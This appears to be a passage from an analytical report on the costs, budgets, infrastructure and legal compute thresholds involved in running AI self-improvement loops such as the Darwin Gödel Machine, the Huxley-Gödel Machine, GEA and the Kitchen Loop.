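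Comparing two search methods requires repeating whole runs, whose results vary more. Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, ran each method twelve times and compared the results in pairs. With GPT-4o on short Python problems, their method beat the Huxley-Gödel Machine's way of choosing parents by 1.92 points, with an interval from −0.87 to 4.70. That interval implies that the difference had a standard deviation of about 4.4 points across runs. By the same reasoning as above, detecting a real 1.92-point gain would take about 41 runs of each method, or roughly 350,000 evaluations per method at their 8,496 evaluations a run. They could afford twelve runs partly because the problems were short. At $5.83 an evaluation, even one run would have cost about $50,000.

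### Harder tasks, more candidates and smaller gains

As agents improve, their benchmark scores approach 100% and vary less, so improvements take fewer tasks to detect. Detecting an improvement from 90% to 95% takes about 430 unpaired tasks, compared with 1,570 for a gain of the same size near 50%. But that improvement also requires halving the remaining failures, some of which may come from faulty tests that no agent can pass. Researchers then move to a harder benchmark, where scores return to the middle of the range and detecting a gain of a given size again takes the most tasks.

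Harder tasks also cost more per attempt. Because the scaffold resends the conversation at every step, total input grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Extending the earlier 50-step example to 100 steps raises its input cost about 4 times without caching, from $12.75 to $50.50, and about 3.4 times with caching, from $1.85 to $6.20. An agent that summarises or discards old text would avoid some of this increase but might lose something it needs.

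Gundlach and colleagues found that the average cost of running SWE-bench Verified stayed roughly constant while prices fell, and that it reached thousands of dollars for some models. They also cite a test in which OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at high effort on the ARC puzzles. At that price, testing a single candidate on 60 tasks would cost $180,000, eight times the cost of the DGM's whole run.

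The progress of GEA's best agent shows how gains shrink within a run. Weng and colleagues list seven modifications, apparently in order:

| Modification to the best agent | Gain in score |
|---|---|
| Debugging aid for one software project | 10 points |
| Core agent logic | 10 points |
| Test logic | 22 points |
| Tool for extracting code snippets | 10 points |
| Editing tools, version 1 | 1 point |
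| Editing tools, version 2 | 5 points |
| Editing tools, version 3 | 2 points |

The first four gains averaged 13 points each and the last three averaged under 3. These figures are rough. They add up to 60 points, but the agent's score rose by 51, so they can't all come from the same set of tasks. A 1-point gain is also less than one task out of 60. Only the largest gains are clearly distinguishable from luck, and some of the small ones may not be improvements.

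Gains slowed similarly in other runs. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used about 48 evaluations per point gained in its short run and about 980 in its long one. The runs were too different for this twentyfold difference to measure how quickly gains declined. In the search for a better image-recognition network, one early change produced most of the gain on the smaller benchmark.

One response is to produce more candidates, but this has diminishing returns too. If candidates were independent draws from a bell curve, the best of 10 would average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 would average 2.5 and the best of 1,000 would average 3.2. Each tenfold increase in cost improves the best candidate by less than the one before. A loop that builds on its best candidates can do better, because the whole distribution moves up as the loop runs.

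Testing more candidates also produces more false successes. If a loop tests 80 useless changes at the 5% threshold, about two will look like improvements. Keeping the risk of even one such mistake near 5% requires a stricter threshold, which raises the number of tasks per candidate to about 9.1/δ², or 2.3 times as many.

Many candidates also contribute nothing to the best agent. GEA's best agent drew on 17 of the 60 agents in its run, whereas the best agent in the rerun of the DGM drew on nine. Each run cost $13,000, or about $760 per contributing agent for GEA and $1,440 for the DGM. Sharing experience between branches therefore roughly halved the cost per contributing agent by letting more candidates contribute, not by making each candidate cheaper.

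### Repeating an old result

The DGM run cost about $22,000 and reached 50.0% on SWE-bench in 2025. The estimates below are for repeating it with the same number of candidates and tests, using the cheapest later model that matches Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ability. They assume that the whole bill falls at the same rate.

| Assumed annual fall in cost | Basis | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
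|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | Zhu, list price per token | $13,200 | $7,900 |
| 2.9-fold | Haiku 4.5 against Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $7,500 | $2,600 |
| 4.7-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | $4,700 | $1,000 |
| 13-fold | Roodman, five benchmarks | $1,700 | $130 |

The middle two rows are the most relevant because they cover coding agents, although each is based on little data. The 13-fold rate comes from benchmarks of short questions and games, where a model may reach the same score with far fewer tokens. It may not apply to an agent that has to read a large project and run its tests.

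Weng and colleagues reran the DGM for $13,000, the closest thing to a repeat. The cost fell 1.7-fold, about the one-year drop expected from the slowest row, but the rerun made fewer candidates and used the more expensive Sonnet 4.5 for its last third. A strict repeat with Haiku throughout would probably have cost less.

Someone who only wants a 50% score may not need to search at all. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's long run started from an agent that already solved 53.2% of SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5 mini. Matching the old result would then cost only as much as running that agent.

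### Extending the newest one

Suppose a group wants to raise the score of GEA's best agent another 5 points, from 71% to 76%. It uses Sonnet 4.5 for every test, because a weaker model would lower the score. It produces 60 candidates and tests each on 60 tasks. It then tests the best six on another 560, bringing their total to 620 each, the number a paired test needs if the agents disagree on a fifth of the tasks. SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks, so the group has to find more or repeat some.

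The 60-task screen would often discard the candidate the group is looking for. At a score near 71%, luck moves a 60-task result by about 6 points in either direction. If one candidate really is 5 points better and the other 59 differ only by luck, it reaches the top six only about a third of the time, so the group would need three runs on average to find and confirm it.

| Assumption, each added to the last | Estimated cost of testing |
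|---|---|
| 60 candidates attempt 60 tasks each with Sonnet 4.5 | $22,200 |
| The best six attempt another 560 tasks | $42,900 |
| One run in three finds the better agent | $129,000 |
| A harder benchmark doubles the steps per task | up to $430,000 |

Every row depends on an assumption that could be wrong, and the last row assumes that the total cost grows as fast as the input cost. A better way of proposing changes could produce several good candidates in one run, which would remove most of the cost in the third row. Even so, the cost in the second row alone is more than three times the $13,000 that GEA cost, for a tenth of GEA's gain.

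The two projections point in opposite directions because one is for repeating a result and the other is for extending it. Repeating a result keeps the model's ability, the number of candidates and the tests the same, so only the price changes. Extending a result means paying for the newest model, whose price per token has hardly fallen, and using it on more tests to find a smaller gain. Once someone had run the $129,000 search, the cost of repeating it would start to fall too.

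Loops that train models also get cheaper over time if the experiments stay the same size. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the cost of a fixed amount of chip performance falls by about 30% a year. At that rate, a $24 night of Karpathy's autoresearch would cost about $17 after one year. But a developer that has to confirm each discovery on a frontier model faces rising costs. Hindustan Times reports that the cost of training frontier language models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

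## Who can pay for and run these loops today

An individual can pay for the smallest of the published runs, and a university group with a good grant can pay for most of them. A loop that trains a new frontier model for every candidate would strain even a frontier developer's budget.

### Budgets from an individual to a frontier developer

An individual with $100 can pay for one run of Gödel Agent ($15), one of the searches by Fu and colleagues ($34 to $87), or a few nights of Karpathy's autoresearch on a rented GPU ($24 a night plus API calls). SICA, at $7,000, is beyond most people's hobby budget. Free API credit rarely helps a person working alone, because OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* limits eligibility to nonprofits and to researchers at academic institutions and other research organisations.

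University groups often have chips but little cash. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Only 10% had access to H100s. The survey was small and recruited respondents by word of mouth, Twitter and Slack. It is also more than two years old, but *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still relies on it for data on academic GPU access.

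An average self-play run in the GameSmith study used 760 H100-hours, or about eight days on four H100s. Khandelwal and colleagues found that training a model with 1 billion parameters takes 8 days on four H100s and 18 on four of the older A100s. At that ratio, an average GameSmith run would take about 18 days on four A100s, and the whole study would take about 11 months.

Loops that only call an API need no GPUs, but someone has to pay for the calls. OpenAI offers researchers up to $1,000 in API credits, which would cover 11 of Fu and colleagues' $87 searches or less than a twentieth of a Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) run. Larger grants are usually limited to particular subjects. Thinking Machines offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*), and Anthropic has offered the same amount over six months for work on rare genetic diseases.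 Anthropic also gives free credits for alignment research (*What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, 2026).

A university group can assemble such a budget from several sources. For the DGM, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge support from two Canadian research bodies, a Schmidt Futures grant, a federal research grant and a private donor.

Governments also lend out computing time. In the United States, the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer. The grant-search site Granted AI values each allocation at roughly $30,000 to $500,000, though it advises applicants to check with the sponsor. Bruch (2026) reports that the National Science Foundation (NSF) has awarded $35 million over five years to run a permanent version. Access is uneven, as researchers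 at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of the users of national computing resources from 2014 to 2023.

A funded start-up can treat a loop as an alternative to hiring. *The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026) estimates that a senior engineer costs $12,000 to $25,000 a month including overheads, so one DGM run costs about as much as one or two months of an engineer's time. That could be worthwhile for a company that will use the improved agent every day. Credits may cover part of the cost. The directory page *OpenAI for Startups*, checked in September 2026, values Anthropic's start-up offer at up to $45,000 in discounts and credits and lists OpenAI's as discontinued, but it is a personal site and a weak source.

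A frontier developer could run any of the published experiments without a special budget, given how much its researchers already spend on agents each day. But a loop that trains candidate successor models can become unaffordable even for a frontier developer. Ten candidates at Grok 4's estimated $490 million each would cost $4.9 billion, about as much as OpenAI spent on all its R&D compute in 2024.

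The budgets below are examples chosen for illustration.

| Who | Example budget | Published runs it covers | Runs it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | $300 | Gödel Agent, Fu and colleagues' searches, several nights of autoresearch | SICA, DGM |
| University group without a large grant | $1,000 in credits and four GPUs | The same, plus one GameSmith self-play run | DGM, the whole GameSmith study |
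| University group with a large grant | $50,000 | DGM with both of its baselines ($42,000) | Several repeats of the DGM |
| Start-up | $200,000 | Every published run, with some repeats | Training a frontier model |
| Frontier developer | Billions of dollars | Every published run, many times over | Dozens of full-size frontier models as candidates |

### What a flat subscription buys

Coding agents are also sold by monthly subscription, and a heavy user can consume far more than the fee would buy at API prices. Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *Beyond the Library*. Their system, Theo, runs inside Anthropic's Claude Code and translates mathematical papers into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each proof. They logged every token it used on seven papers. At list prices, one paper came to $2,480 and all seven to $13,681, but they had paid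 about $1,200 for six months of a $200-a-month plan.

The subscription was therefore about 11 times cheaper. On a separate set of 32 competition problems, it was about six times cheaper, costing roughly $150 instead of $939. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues write that the gap "is about pricing, not compute". The chips did the same work either way, so a provider can close the gap by raising the fee or tightening the usage limits.

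Saving money through a subscription also takes longer. Over six months, one subscription provided about $2,280 of use a month at list prices. At that rate, the DGM's $22,000 of calls would cost about $1,900 but take nearly ten months, compared with two weeks for the actual run. This estimate assumes that the limits stay the same and that a loop's calls use up the allowance as Theo's did.

Roy's Kitchen Loop shows what continuous use costs. An agent acts as a demanding user of a software product, tries its features, writes up whatever breaks, fixes it and tests the result. Roy ran it on two products at once, a toolkit for automated trading and a service that detects market signals, for $305 to $405 a month:

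- $200 for Claude Code, which did most of the work
- $55 for three other AI services that checked it
- $50 to $100 for running automatic tests
- up to $50 for market data

The loop made 1,094 accepted code changes over seven weeks. Roy puts the cost at $0.38 per change, but seven weeks of those bills works out to between $0.45 and $0.60 per change.

Theo doesn't improve itself. The Kitchen Loop mostly changes other software, but it also fixed at least 17 faults in its own tooling, and Roy has run it on its own code. He didn't measure whether the repaired loop was better at making improvements. These prices therefore show how cheaply an agent can work for months, but not what it would cost to improve the agent's own ability on a subscription.

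Model developers also give subscriptions away. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reports that the offer runs through 2027, includes GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and lets each researcher invite four collaborators. OpenAI limits the offer to selected institutions, according to its *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. Anthropic has opened 10,000 one-year places for scientists, free at the standard level or $15 a month for five times the usage. An account like this may be worth more than $1,000 of API credit to a university group that isn't in a hurry.

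### Limits that money doesn't remove

Providers limit how many calls a customer can make in a given time, and Zhang and colleagues used o3-mini to test agents on Polyglot partly to avoid Claude's limits. The search also takes time because an agent can't become a parent until it has been created and tested. On SWE-bench, the DGM worked through 80 candidates in two weeks, two at a time, which comes to about eight hours each. Running more in parallel would shorten the search, but each new candidate would then build on fewer finished ones.

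Some respondents to the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues reported queues of two to three days on shared university clusters, and longer ones before conference deadlines. For 41% of respondents, the cluster couldn't run one job across several machines, which makes larger models difficult to train even for researchers willing to wait.

OpenAI's research credits cover only its publicly available models, while its own staff were working with Astra weeks before any customer could. This matters because a weak base model can stall a self-improvement loop, as GPT-3.5 did in the Self-Taught Optimizer experiments.

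Engineering skill can substitute for a lot of hardware. With default settings, a 1-billion-parameter model took 41 days to train on four A100s. Khandelwal and colleagues cut the time to 18 days by searching through combinations of known techniques, and the best combination was on average 2.3 times faster than the median. Companies now sell some of this skill as a service. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a service that schedules the GPUs and saves the results, so a user can fine-tune a large open-weight model with a few lines of Python.

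Someone still has to keep the loop running. The Kitchen Loop once merged nothing for 62 hours because a label marking changes for attention never expired. For about 20 iterations, it also tested its demonstration programs without a required access key, which made those tests worthless. Roy estimates that a person spends 30 to 60 minutes a week on the loop when it runs smoothly, and more when it doesn't.

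A loop also needs a test that it can run automatically and that is hard to cheat. Roy advises against using the Kitchen Loop for exploratory research, or where the right answer is hard to observe or success is a matter of taste. Good test suites also take longer to run as they grow. His full suite for the trading toolkit went from about 90 minutes to 150 over 122 iterations. On the signal service, the loop ran short of useful work for about 40 iterations because the remaining problems were in code it couldn't change.

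Academics also spend time applying for funding. The share of NSF proposals funded fell from 26% to 19% in the 2025 financial year, according to Allen and Taufer, or about one in five. They note that grants don't cover the effort spent on failed proposals.

### Open-weight models

Once a group has downloaded an open-weight model, the provider can't cut off access, impose a rate limit or retire the model halfway through an experiment. The group can also repeat the experiment years later with the same model. Several published loops use such models, including the Mendel Gödel Machine and the Polyglot experiments on the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

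Anyone who runs a model themselves pays for hardware instead of tokens. At one byte per parameter, a common level of compression, a model with 20 billion parameters needs 20 gigabytes and just fits on an RTX 3090, a gaming GPU that cost $1,300 in 2024. A model with 400 billion parameters needs 400 gigabytes, or five A100s, for its weights alone, and more memory for the conversations it is processing. A machine with eight A100s cost a little under $200,000 in 2024, compared with about $650,000 to reserve the same capacity from Amazon for five years.

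Spread over five years of constant use, buying the machine costs about $0.57 per GPU-hour, compared with about $1.86 for reserving one. If a group's loops kept the chips busy less than about a third of the time, renting by the hour at $1.86 would cost less than buying. These figures leave out electricity and the staff who maintain the machine. A group can also rent an open-weight model from a hosting company and change companies if the terms get worse, which keeps most of the independence of owning a machine.

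Running these loops without a closed model may also mean accepting a weaker one. In RSI Arena, the agent that built the best assistant ran on GPT-6 Astra, a closed model.

### What the law counts

Several laws use training compute to decide which AI models need extra oversight. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ FLOP and reserves its strictest requirements for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

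The European Commission's 2025 guidelines add a much lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, which brings lighter duties such as documentation. The table estimates the cost of reaching each threshold, assuming an H100 costs $2.50 per hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

| Threshold | FLOP | GPU-hours | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | 69,000 | $174,000 |
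| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 6.9 million | $17 million |
| California and New York, frontier model | 10²⁶ | 69 million | $174 million |

A loop that rewrites only its scaffold adds no training compute, because it trains no model. The DGM run raised its agent's benchmark score by 30 percentage points but did not change the training compute of the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That training compute would be the same even if the run had cost $22 million.

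Loops that change a model's weights add to its training compute total. Fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data count along with the original training under the AI Act's explanatory text, and fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count under California's law. Published experiments add little. All of the roughly 13,000 GPU-hours in RSI Arena could have supplied about 1.9 × 10²² FLOP, a fifth of the lowest threshold.

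Someone who modifies a model may take on the legal duties of its original developer. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model the size of GPT-4, that is about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or some $12 million at the prices above. California's wording is less clear about someone who does a little fine-tuning on another company's frontier model.

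A FLOP threshold can therefore miss a capability gain that comes entirely from a scaffold. Other rules narrow this gap. The developer of the base model keeps its own duties, and California requires the largest developers to address catastrophic risks from using their frontier models internally, which should cover a loop inside the company. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. But an outside group that runs a scaffold loop on someone else's model has no comparable duty under these compute rules.

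### Can many people take part?

Besides the $15 and $34 runs, other evidence suggests that self-improvement is already within reach of many people. Improvements are easy to copy. Zhang and colleagues released their code, so a person who can't afford a $22,000 search can start from its result. The improved scaffold also helped a newer model than the one it was developed with. A university-led team came close to matching human designers. On the same 200 SWE-bench tasks, its best agent solved two fewer than OpenHands, the best open-source agent with reproduced results.

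Studies of published research offer weaker support. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found no strong correlation between how much computing papers used and whether their authors worked in universities or industry. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) bases the claim in its title on papers from leading language-technology conferences. But Hao and colleagues also found that papers that used more computing tended to have more citations. Citations are also a poor measure of whether a loop makes AI more capable.

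The opposing view is that cheap loops make small improvements to models that were expensive to train, and that the improvements that matter need a frontier developer's compute. Zhang and colleagues concede part of this, describing the DGM as "inherently limited" by its base model. Giving the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent a better base model also improved it more than the long search had. A user may therefore gain more by waiting for the next base model than from a cheap search, and only a few companies can make that model. Allen and Taufer report that in 2024 industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models and Epoch AI identified none from academia.

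Part of the disagreement is about what counts as self-improvement. If improving an agent without changing its underlying model counts, many people can already take part, and some have. If the loop must produce a better base model, the published experiments give outsiders little reason to think they can take part, because the loops they can afford train only small models.

That doesn't show that frontier-scale loops work. No developer has published a complete loop at that scale with its cost and result, so the claim that such loops would be more consequential is based on the cost of frontier training and on gains from larger models. Results from RSI Arena can't answer this, because no agent there used more than about 1,500 GPU-hours.

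The most informative test would be a frontier training run that uses changes cheap loops found on small models. If many of the changes worked, a university group with four GPUs could contribute to frontier models without training one, as long as a developer adopted its findings. The closest published attempt is Anthropic's single production trial, which outsiders can't repeat because they don't have access to the training system.
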